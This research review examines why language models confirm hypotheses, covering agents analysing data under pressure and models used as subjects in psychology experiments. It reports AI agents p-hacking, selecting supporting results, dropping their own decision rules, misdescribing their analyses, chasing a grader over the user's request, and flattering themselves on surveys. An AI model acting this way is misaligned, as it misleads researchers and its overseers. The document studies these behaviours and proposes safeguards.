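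| New hypothesis with no published result | Confirms it as readily as a famous one | Confirms it only if the model has learned a general script | Confirms it if that looks like the answer that scores | Confirms it if asked to, or if the cue is credible |
| Task with another experiment's name on it | Shifts towards what the name suggests the experimenter wants | Shifts towards the named experiment's result, unless the model recognises the real task | Shifts towards what the name suggests the task rewards | Shifts towards the named effect if the name reads as a request |
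| Famous experiment whose experimenter expects the opposite of the published result | Follows the experimenter's expectation | Follows the published result if the model recalls it | Follows whichever result seems to score | Follows a request, but weighs an expectation against the published evidence |
| Impersonal rubric, with no one to please | No shift towards the rubric | No shift towards the rubric | Shifts towards what the rubric rewards, even at the expense of the task | Follows the rubric if it reads as part of the task |
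| Cue from a third party | Little shift, unless the cue hints at the experimenter's own view | About the same shift whoever gives the cue | Shifts if the third party seems to control the score | Ignores a bystander's wish, but shifts more for a more credible source |
| Hypothesis that is unflattering to the model or unwelcome to its developer | Confirms it if the experimenter seems to hope for it, unless training discouraged that answer | Confirms it if stories and research papers usually do | Gives whichever answer seems to pass the test | Confirms it if asked for a demonstration |

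Comparing base models with later versions gives only limited evidence about why a model confirms a hypothesis. Yao and colleagues found that base models already move towards an answer suggested in the prompt, but if a base model confirms the hypothesis, that doesn't show whether it was following a script or using the suggestion as evidence. Training on example conversations complicates the comparison further, because it can pass on habits that another model learned from preference optimization.

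Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name but has not yet tried it. A researcher could describe a conformity task as a study of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. This would help to show whether the model responds to the name or recognises the experiment from its content. It would be less useful for explaining why the model follows a name, since all four accounts are compatible with its doing so. Keeping the right name and reversing the experimenter's expectation would be more informative. If a model is told that it is in Asch's experiment and that the researcher expects it to resist the group, the approval account predicts that it will resist, while a model that recalls Asch's result should conform.

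An impersonal rubric leaves no person whose approval the model might be seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rubric even conflicts with the user. The user asked a late training version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered "4", which agreement with the user can't explain. The researchers chose the example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and the model could also have misread the stray data as an instruction.

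The best comparison for cues from third parties is in *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. The prompts included an opinion attributed either to a named person or to the user. In all six models for which *BASIL* reported this comparison, changing the name to "I" moved the answer further towards the opinion. On average, this change multiplied the odds by 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The extra shift supports the approval account, because the opinion was the same in both cases.

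In GPT-4o mini, however, a named person's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.4, and attributing the opinion to the user instead raised them by only another 8%. Most of the shift in that model can therefore be explained without reference to the user's approval. But Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it, so even a third party's opinion can be a clue to what the user believes.

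When an experimenter expects a model to behave badly, the answer that confirms the hypothesis differs from the one the test appears to reward. Suppose a safety researcher expects a model to lie to avoid being shut down. A model that goes along with the researcher would lie, and so might one that continues a familiar science-fiction plot. A model that answers according to what safety tests seem to reward would more likely tell the truth. But if the researcher hopes to find an honest model, honesty both pleases the researcher and appears to earn a good score, so an honest reply doesn't show which incentive produced it.

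### Why the accounts are hard to separate

All four accounts can be true of one model, because each stage of training changes what the model learned earlier. Training text may have taught it a famous result, people's preferences may have taught it to agree with users, and scored tasks may have taught it to look for what a rubric rewards. A prompt that names the experiment, states the result the researcher hopes for and asks for an answer in a fixed format could trigger all of these at once.

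One account can also depend on another. According to the forum post, a model's guesses about graders come from the same kind of text that would supply its scripts. Preference optimization often uses a reward model, which is itself a grader, so a model could learn during this stage either to agree with people or to guess what the reward model scores highly. The two habits would produce the same answers whenever agreement scored well.

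This makes the approval and grader accounts especially hard to tell apart. Højmark and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law favored a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that follows a grader may be trying to serve users it expects to want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues solved this by giving the grader and the other party opposite preferences. In an equivalent experiment on hypotheses, a researcher would hope for one result while the scoring rule rewarded the other.

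The approval and instruction accounts are also hard to separate, because "I hope to show X" expresses a wish and perhaps a request. To distinguish them, a researcher could add, "Please answer exactly as you would if I had not told you this." A model that is only following instructions should then try to ignore the hope, whereas a habit of agreeing might still affect its answer. The test is imperfect, because a model may be unable to ignore something it has read even when it tries to.

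The forum post concedes that its own cases might just be sycophancy or sophisticated instruction-following. It suggests looking for cases where the scoring conflicts with the task, or where a rigid rubric sets the score and there is nobody to please. If following such a rubric made a model do the task worse, the grader account would be the better explanation.

The script and evidence explanations may be the hardest pair to tell apart. "Research suggests X" makes a base model more likely to continue the text with a confirming result, which is also what we would expect if the model treated the sentence as evidence. Making the source less credible does not clearly distinguish the two, because texts about discredited studies often go on to report that the effect failed to appear.

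## Experiments with models as data analysts for a researcher who wants a result

When a language model analyses data for a researcher, any tendency it has to confirm hypotheses can bias the finding even if every participant behaved naturally. An analyst has to decide which observations to drop, what to adjust for and which of several results to report, and each decision can make the hoped-for result more likely.

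To measure this, researchers give a model the same data several times and change only what the prompt reveals about the result someone wants. Some researchers invent the data so that they know the right answer. This cue about the wanted result can affect the estimate (the number an analysis produces) or the verdict (the model's conclusion about the hypothesis, based on its numbers). If three of six estimates favour a hypothesis, two honest analysts can agree on all six and still disagree about whether they support it.

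### "Determine whether" and "show that"

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, asked 14 models whether hospitals raise their prices after a merger. They invented five years of prices for six departments in 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. The mergers eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in the other three departments, so the average eventual effect across all six was about 4.2%. Because the rises came gradually, a competent analysis that pools all the months and departments yields only about 2%.

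The neutral prompt said that the user wanted "to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after merging. A second prompt said the user wanted "to show that" they do, and a third that they do not. Each model could run code and answered each prompt 30 times (15 for Google's models, which cost more to run). Allen and Peterson then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops and the prices as revenue, which brought the total to 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates from each response without being told which model or prompt had produced it.

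In the strongest models, asking for a price rise tended to raise the estimate, and asking for no rise lowered it. The drop was especially large in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, the newest models in the test. The relabelled data gave much the same pattern.

To compare models, Allen and Peterson calculated a compliance score for each department from the average estimates under the neutral prompt and the "did not raise prices" prompt:

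compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model finds a rise of 8% under the neutral prompt and 2% under pressure, its compliance is 0.75. A score of 0 means that the pressure made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the effect vanished. Models that were more accurate under the neutral prompt often had higher average compliance across departments.

That trade-off is less certain than the shifts themselves. The ratio is unreliable when the neutral estimate is close to zero, as it should be in the three departments where the merger had no effect. A model that puts the effect in oncology at 0.2% under the neutral prompt and at −0.2% under pressure gets a compliance score of 2 for a trivial change. Accurate models are the most likely to give such small estimates, so the formula may exaggerate their compliance. But the overall estimates don't have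 this problem, and they also fell sharply in the newest models.

The prompts also changed which methods the models used. Models made a standard adjustment for fixed differences between hospitals most often when the prompt was neutral. Very few responses allowed for the gradual rise in prices, and those that did came disproportionately from the strongest models when the user wanted to show an increase. In those cases the user's wish led to a better analysis, though for a bad reason.

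Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant could present its findings charitably, or suggest other analyses, without changing its conclusions. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the models fell short of it. Both slanted prompts stated the wish and then told the model to use the dataset "to show this effect", so a model that was only following instructions would behave much like one trying to please.

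### Asking for criticism and asking for good news

A researcher's request can also conflict with the result the researcher probably hopes for. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of study results, presented as the user's own. One summary described a real effect, and another described an apparent effect that was explained by response length. A third described a study large enough to show that any effect was negligible, and a fourth described a study too small to show whether there was an effect.

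The user asked for a neutral account, an honest one, the strongest possible positive case, or the most brutal criticism possible. None of the prompts asked for a false statement. Balani and Panda collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in all. A judge model was given the correct interpretation and marked whether each response drew a wrong conclusion about the data or only used a slanted tone.

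| Responses with a wrong conclusion | Neutral | Honest | Positive case | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Effect explained by length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Unclear result, small study | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 100% mostly reflects an error closer to the opposite of sycophancy. Most of those responses declined to claim a positive effect but then called the result a credible finding of no effect, which such a small study can't establish. In the whole experiment, the judge found only five responses that made the results look better than they were. The request for good news mostly changed the tone, mainly where the study had found nothing. The request for criticism also changed the substance. The model cast doubt on a real effect by citing the sample size or by treating the similar results across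 tasks as suspicious.

People who describe a study they ran usually hope it worked, so the user probably did not hope to hear criticism. The model followed the request for criticism anyway, which fits the instruction account better than the approval account. But the prompt told the model to concentrate exclusively on weaknesses, so a one-sided list may have been an obedient answer that the judge counted as a mistaken belief. There was also only one summary for each kind of result, so the 30 responses in a cell show how reliably the model reacted to that summary. Harsh criticism of the second summary would have been correct, which partly explains the row of zeros.

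### A belief and an instruction, tested on the same question

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, directly compared the effects of a belief and an instruction on coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write programs and run them over many steps without supervision. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, using international survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed.

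Each agent did the whole job, from planning the analysis to writing the conclusion, 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt only set the task. The second began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies" and favours tougher immigration laws. The third told the agent to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

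| Prompt | Claude Code: estimates significantly in favour | Claude Code: verdicts of support | Codex: estimates significantly in favour | Codex: verdicts of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19% | 2 of 20 | 23% | 3 of 20 |
| Assigned belief | no detectable change | 5 of 20 | no detectable change | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 26% | 18 of 20 | 25% | 5 of 20 |

The assigned belief changed which countries and statistical models the agents used, but it barely changed the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations in both agents. Among the human teams, those most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013 and neutral teams had an average of −0.001, although two of the 24 teams in each group concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

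The instruction to select supporting results greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but had little effect on its estimates, so anyone who checked only the regressions would have missed most of its effect. Results and conclusions were also loosely connected in the human teams, where the share of supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

Codex barely changed its verdicts. The share of its estimates that were significantly against the hypothesis fell from 16% to 5%, but the difference was within the range of chance, so it is weak evidence on whether the instruction steered its analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues also take this fall as a sign that it did not, but an agent looking for support would produce fewer contrary results.

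According to Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code reached its new verdicts mainly by omitting decision rules, such as "declare support if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". In the ordinary condition, 11 of its 20 plans contained such a rule, and none of those 11 runs declared support. Under the instruction to select, eight of the 20 plans contained one. But 18 runs declared support, so at least six of them had a rule in their plan. Three runs openly loosened their criteria. More often, a run seems to have written a rule in its plan and then left it out of its conclusion, since only two of the 20 conclusions quoted one, compared with ten in the ordinary condition.

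The comparison between belief and instruction has a weakness as a test of sycophancy, because the prompt assigned the belief to the agent and gave no information about what the user thought. A model that agrees with users had no stated opinion to agree with, though a user who writes such a prompt might share the belief.

### When an assigned belief does change the answer

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result from the same immigration question. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief for or against the hypothesis and told them all to analyse the data rigorously, without requesting a particular finding. They did the same for questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, with 20 agents for each belief.

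Each agent worked in ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs reported opposite results on average. They estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and their estimates differed by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 points between human researchers with opposite views. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, a gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

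The two groups had nearly identical estimates after the first round, according to logs of every analysis. The estimates diverged as each group tried more of the measures that favoured its side, and diverged further when the agents picked their final results. In one pair of runs, both agents found that immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and planned further adjustments. Reviewers would have had trouble objecting to either reaction. A separate AI reviewer passed 86% of the final analyses, and in a sample of 40, a majority of the human reviewers passed 78%.

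Several differences between the experiments could explain their different results. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. Their agents had to run 100 analyses and choose one, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything an agent had run, which hides any selection at the end. The agents in the Alizadeh experiment also ran fewer analyses per attempt, about 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, which left less time for a belief to influence the search. The particular agent probably matters less, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4.

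Even so, a belief assigned to the model differs from a belief held by its user. Telling a model that it is a researcher who opposes immigration could lead it to play that researcher, including the biases attributed to such people in its training data. The script account predicts this, and it is also a plausible way to follow an instruction to play a role.

### A request that the model refuses, and one that it accepts

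In February 2026 Samuel Asher and five co-authors reported 640 runs in which Claude Code and Codex analysed four published political science datasets that had shown little or no effect. They tested whether the agents would p-hack, or keep trying analyses until one came out statistically significant. According to Balani and Panda, the prompts applied increasing pressure. When the user openly asked for significant results, both agents refused, calling this scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when a prompt presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater for studies whose design left the analyst more choices.

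The agents did what the prompt asked when it described the work in acceptable terms. If they were simply trying to give the user the desired result, the open request should have worked best, because it made the wish plainest. This counts against the approval account as a full explanation. A weaker version could still hold, because developers train models to refuse misconduct, and that training could override a tendency to please when a request is blatant enough to trigger it.

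Newer agents readily search for a significant result when the request sounds innocent. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". By the usual convention, a result is significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong when there is no effect, is 0.05 or less. An analyst who chose one test in advance would therefore report a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%.

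The user in this experiment explicitly asked for a finding but had no hypothesis to confirm. The agents sometimes tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but the correction was inadequate because they had also chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. Their descriptions of their own conduct were also unreliable, as some were highly selective about results while claiming not to be. Others, given a real dataset, used the same analysis regardless of the result.

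### A sentence about earlier research

A hypothesis cue can also be a claim about the evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) asked agents to forecast the monthly returns of an invented investment. The agents received a long series of past returns with eight possible predictors, and had to say whether their best model would forecast better than the historical average. In some samples one predictor had a weak but real relationship with returns, and in others none did.

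Liu ran three agents on the same 160 samples with three versions of the instructions. One version had no extra sentence, another added that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal, and the third added that such forecasting was very unlikely to work.

| How often the agent expected to beat the average | Sceptical sentence | No sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
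| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Part of Terra's shift has a technical cause. Liu built these samples by reusing shocks from a limited pool, so stretches of returns repeated, and some of Terra's forecasting models exploited the repetition. Counting all those runs in the way least favourable to the finding reduces the difference between the optimistic and sceptical sentences from 53 points to 42, which is still large.

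Some of the movement is reasonable. Suppose the data are three times as likely if a signal exists as if it does not. Someone who starts out thinking a signal 50% likely should end at 75%, and someone who starts at 10% should end at 25%. Given the same data, the first should expect the forecast to succeed and the second should not. Liu's agents also had to state a probability of success, and in every case they gave a positive verdict if and only if that probability was at least 50%. Their verdicts were therefore forecasts, which should take earlier research into account.

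The optimistic sentence also raised positive verdicts in the samples with no real predictor, so it did more than help the agents notice real signals. This doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because anyone who trusts a report will make more mistakes when it is false. But the agents were already overconfident without encouragement. In a related set of samples with no added sentence, their models beat the average after 35 to 48% of positive verdicts, while the probabilities the agents had stated for those verdicts averaged 59 to 69%. An optimistic sentence would push such agents further from the truth unless the research behind it was strong.

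The verdict is much harder to defend if the researcher wants an independent test. A researcher who has read the earlier studies, mentions them in the prompt and then treats the agent's verdict as new evidence counts those studies twice. The agent could avoid this by reporting what the new data show on their own and then how the earlier studies change its forecast.

Liu's result mainly supports the part of the instruction account that treats cues as evidence, because the sentence was about research and did not express hope for a particular result. The sentence could still have suggested what the user expected to find, and the experiment did not test the same claim from someone unconnected with the user.

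### Chatbots that supply the examples

Users can also get biased evidence from a chatbot without asking it to analyse anything. Batista and Griffiths worked out how an agreeable assistant's examples could mislead a careful reasoner, and tested the idea on 557 people. In their version of a classic puzzle, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and tried to find it. An ordinary chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, and its effects were comparable to those of a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn without regard to their guesses found the rule about five times as often.

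The harm is clear, but sycophancy may not be the cause. People working alone on the original puzzle also tended to test their guesses with examples that fitted them. A chatbot could have picked up that habit from human writing, or it could have treated the mention of a guess as a request to illustrate it.

### A wish or a request?

Compared by type of cue, these experiments favour the instruction account. In the clearest comparison, Claude Code gave 5 verdicts of support after an assigned belief and 18 after an instruction, with the same data and hypothesis. The refusals in Asher's experiment and the harsh reviews in Balani and Panda's also indicate that a model may do what a prompt asks even when the user would most like to hear something else.

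However, these experiments haven't fairly tested the approval account, because none of the prompts expressed a user's hope by itself. The hope came with an order to demonstrate the result, or the belief belonged to the agent, or the cue was a claim about published evidence. Allen and Peterson's design could test the account fairly if the user stated a hope for one result or the other but asked the model to report whatever the data show.

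Allen and Peterson suggest that the strongest models shift most because they are better at reading what a user wants, and that training on human ratings may reward this. Stronger models are usually better at following instructions too, so the trend doesn't favour either explanation. All of these experiments used finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the shifts.

### Decision rules and other safeguards

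An obvious remedy is to tell the agent in advance what would count as support. Liu tried this in a separate experiment, with new samples that did not have the repetition problem. The basic instructions asked the agents to build a model they believed would beat the historical average, but allowed them to conclude that none would. That is itself a mild hint about the hoped-for answer, and every agent had a higher rate of false positives than a conventional statistical test. Liu then added one sentence that allowed a positive verdict only if the agent would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every version of the analysis it had tried.

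| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Real signals detected, no rule | Real signals detected, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The real signals in this comparison were weak, explaining 1% of the variation in returns. On the same samples, the conventional test had 8% false positives and detected 56% of the signals. Any stricter standard misses more real effects, so some loss was unavoidable. Opus lost about as much as expected, since the conventional test detects about 39% of such signals at a similarly low false positive rate. Sol and Terra lost far more than necessary, since the conventional test still detects about 25% with false positives held to 1%. Naming a threshold in a sentence isn't the same as explaining how to apply it, and these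 two agents apparently became too cautious to be of much use.

Liu did not combine the rule with the optimistic and sceptical sentences, so we don't know whether the rule would stop a cue from affecting the verdict. The immigration experiment suggests it might not, because most of the Claude Code runs that wrote down a rule still reached the verdict the prompt encouraged. A rule is safer if someone other than the agent applies it. When Liu used a fixed test to check the agents' forecasts on later data they had not seen, false positives stayed at or below 5%, and the test detected 25 to 28% of the weak signals.

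Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for analyses that an agent has already finished. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun it on many random subsets of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so more often on subsets where that analysis looks impressive, its choice depended on the result. The ratio of the two frequencies measures how much:

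λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks at least as strong) / (how often it picks it overall)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by λ gives the probability of a result this strong, given that the agent chose to report this analysis and there is no real effect. In a reanalysis of immigration data, GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to pick its analysis when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. Multiplying by 2.42 raises a p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced false positives to nearly 5%. It requires many reruns and works only if the agent chooses analyses in a reasonably stable way.

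Miao and colleagues instead ask how unusual a reported result is among all the defensible analyses someone could have run. They have agents with opposing and neutral beliefs produce thousands of analyses, remove the flawed ones, and calculate what share of the rest give results at least as extreme as the reported one. This cost about $100 for the immigration question. Of the results human researchers had reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. A low share is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove bias, because the best analysis can also be rare. In Allen and Peterson's hospital data, it was correct to allow for the gradual rise in prices, but hardly any responses did.

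These safeguards cover the agent's choices but not the researcher's. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the prompt does not depend on the data. A researcher who dislikes the first answer, rewords the question and runs the agent again has made a further selection, and rerunning the agent on the final prompt will not reveal it.

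## Experiments with models as the subjects of psychology studies

Some researchers run psychology experiments on language models to learn about the models themselves, such as whether they give in to a group. Others use the models as cheap substitutes for human participants, to learn what people would do. In both cases the model takes the place of Orne's volunteers and can spoil the result by producing whatever the experiment seems meant to show.

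### The same experiment with and without its name

The most direct evidence comes from PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments that Bose ran on models. In the named condition, the instructions named the experiment, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. In the blind condition, they presented the same task as a routine exercise. Each experiment had a textbook version and a version with invented content. Bose also varied the model's persona. Some prompts gave it none, some described it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, and others described it as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others.

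That makes 12 versions of each experiment, and Bose ran each version 20 times with 8 to 12 questions. The published data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two experiments that did not work as planned.

In the conformity experiment, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answered. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in the blind condition. In the named condition, it followed the group on 83.3% of the trials with Asch's lines and 39.2% of those with invented symbols. Two of Meta's Llama models followed the group on fewer than 1% of trials in every version. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer before choosing the group's, so it had apparently not misjudged the lines.

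Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. In the framing experiment, people tend to choose a sure outcome over a gamble when the options mention lives saved, and the gamble when the same options mention deaths. In the sunk cost experiment, people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The anchoring score runs from 0, when the number just shown to the model (the anchor) has no effect on its estimate, to 1, when the estimate equals the anchor.

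| Size of the effect (no persona) | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk cost | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

### What the patterns say about the four accounts

gpt-oss-120B did not follow the group in the blind condition, so it does not have a general tendency to do so. The name made the difference, and all four accounts can explain why. The model could have inferred from the name what the researcher hoped to see, recalled a published result, guessed what would score well, or treated the name as an instruction to conform.

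The invented content narrows this down a little. The name was the same for lines and for symbols, and so was any wish or request it conveyed, but the effect fell by half. The approval and instruction accounts don't predict such a fall, whereas a model that partly relied on descriptions of Asch's lines would show one. Llama 3.3 70B is a more striking case. When Bose combined the name with the agreeable persona, it conformed on 46% of trials with lines and 4% with symbols. (The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the symbol questions even without a group.)

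However, gpt-oss-120B's 83% conformity rate exaggerated Asch's finding. His participants resisted the group more often than they followed it, so a model that imitated a typical participant would usually give the right answer. gpt-oss-120B behaved as if it had learned that people in this experiment conform, but not how often.

The framing results are evidence against recall of a particular result, because the named effect was larger on the invented scenario than on the famous one. Bose notes that a model could still produce the effect from a general script, since it may have learned that framing experiments are supposed to show a difference. The results also fit the approval and instruction accounts. But each version used a single scenario, so the gap between 62 and 79 points may reflect only differences between the two scenarios.

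Naming the experiment didn't change the results for anchoring or sunk cost, which is hard for every account to explain. On invented quantities, the anchoring score was already close to 1, so naming the experiment could barely raise it. The anchor was also the only information the model had, so using it was arguably sensible. But on general knowledge questions, the score was zero in both conditions, even though the model could easily have shifted its estimates, as a good subject in a study of anchoring would have done. The same applies to sunk cost. So gpt-oss-120B has no general tendency to confirm hypotheses, even when it recognizes the experiment and can produce the expected answer.

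The names may explain part of the difference. A "replication" has a known result to reproduce, while "anchoring bias" is the name of an error, which a model trained to be accurate might take as a warning. The sunk cost prompts also made the right answer obvious by stating that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. But the right answer is also obvious in Asch's line task, and the model abandoned it there.

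The personas had equally uneven effects. The agreeable one raised named conformity from 83% to 97% with lines and from 39% to 86% with symbols, but it reduced the named framing effect from 62 points to 56 and from 79 to 54. If both effects came from a single tendency to please the experimenter, the persona should have strengthened both. However, its wording is about harmony with the group, which is a reason to side with the other participants but not necessarily with the researcher.

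The sceptical persona eliminated conformity and reversed the named framing effect, to −32 and −46 points. This resembles the behaviour of the negativistic subject, who works out the hypothesis and acts against it. A model would also behave roughly this way if it treated "comfortable disagreeing with others" as an instruction to disagree.

### The missing false-label test

Bose has not yet tried giving a task the wrong name, and the conformity result shows why that test matters. The blind textbook version included the lines and the unanimous wrong answers, which are enough for a reader to recognise Asch's experiment, yet gpt-oss-120B answered correctly every time. Either the model did not recognise the experiment, or recognising it was not enough to make it conform.

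It is not yet clear whether the model conformed because of the word "conformity" or because it was told it was in a psychology experiment. If it also conformed when the task was labelled an anchoring study, mentioning a psychology experiment would be enough to make it act out whichever one it recognised. If it answered correctly, the word "conformity" probably produced the original effect.

Even with that test, PsyAgentBench would provide little evidence about the effect of hypotheses themselves, because its prompts named an experiment but never stated what the researcher expected or hoped for. It also covers only three open models, all from 2024 or 2025, and only one for everything except conformity.

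### A subject that refuses

Orne struggled to find any task that his volunteers would refuse, but Bose accidentally found one for gpt-oss-120B in an experiment on favouritism between meaningless groups. In the human version, researchers divide people by a trivial preference, such as whether they like the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and people then give more points to their own group. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide the points. Naming the study raised refusals from 14% to 24% for the painters' groups and lowered them from 19% to 10% for groups with nonsense names assigned by a coin toss. Either persona cut refusals to below 5%.

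Uneven refusals make the remaining answers hard to compare, as when more patients drop out of one arm of a drug trial. The model modestly favoured its own group when it answered in the named condition, but nobody knows how it would have answered in the trials it refused. Bose's program at first counted the refusals as badly formatted answers because they contained curly apostrophes that it did not recognise. Researchers who discard unreadable replies could easily miss uneven refusals like these.

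### Making a good impression

A participant can also distort a study by trying to look good, regardless of the study's hypothesis. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. People generally think it is better to be low in neuroticism and high in extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The researchers varied how many questions the model saw at once, starting a new chat for each batch.

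As the number of questions per batch rose from one to 20, GPT-4's answers became more flattering on every trait. On a five-point scale, its extraversion rose from 3.0 to 3.7 and its neuroticism fell from 2.9 to 2.0. The average change was 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. All the models showed the bias, and it was stronger in the larger and more recent ones.

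Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to models working out that they were being assessed. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. A larger batch might also affect answers in other ways, such as by prompting the model to keep them consistent. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a single question. When the prompt said that the question came from a Big Five survey, the answers shifted about as much as they did with five unlabeled questions. A tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain the bias, because the bias shrank by only about half when the researchers reworded every item as its opposite.

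*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) extends this result more than it repeats it, testing nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and was told to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly shifted all five traits in every model, for a total of 45 changes. When the models instead had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering, only four of the 45 changes were significant, but the answers gave a somewhat less accurate picture of the invented people.

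The prompt in the experiment by Okada and colleagues asked for a good impression, so the experiment shows only that models can fake one when asked. There is some evidence that they also do so unasked. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites research in which models avoided reporting less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

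A model that presents itself as outgoing and calm on a personality questionnaire is behaving like Rosenberg's apprehensive subject. This is not evidence of a good subject in Orne's sense, because the questionnaire gives no sign that the researcher hopes for extraverts. Okada and colleagues see a similarity to sycophancy, in which a model fits its answers to one user's preferences instead of to society's. A researcher could distinguish an apprehensive subject from a good subject by telling the model, "I expect language models to be highly neurotic." An apprehensive subject would still report being calm, while a good subject would report anxiety.

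Neither study included such a condition. No one seems to have told models a new hypothesis in one direction and then in the other, as Woodley and colleagues did with people. That design would distinguish helping the researcher from looking good, and the model could not recall a published result because the hypothesis would be new.

### Should a simulated participant know the design?

Researchers normally keep participants blind to an experiment's design and hypothesis to limit demand effects and keep the situation close to real life. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) argues that this blinding can backfire when a model stands in for people.

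One experiment tested how price affects sales, varying the price of each of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice its normal level. About 1,000 Americans said whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and GPT-4o mini answered the same question 50 times at every price. As prices rose, people said they would buy less often. The model's yes answers first became more common and then less common.

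The problem is that changing the price in a prompt can also change the shopper and the shop that the model simulates. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in other details, its answers gave a more expensive product a higher previous price, more expensive competitors and a longer shelf life. Real participants' circumstances don't change with the price, because they exist before the experimenter assigns it.

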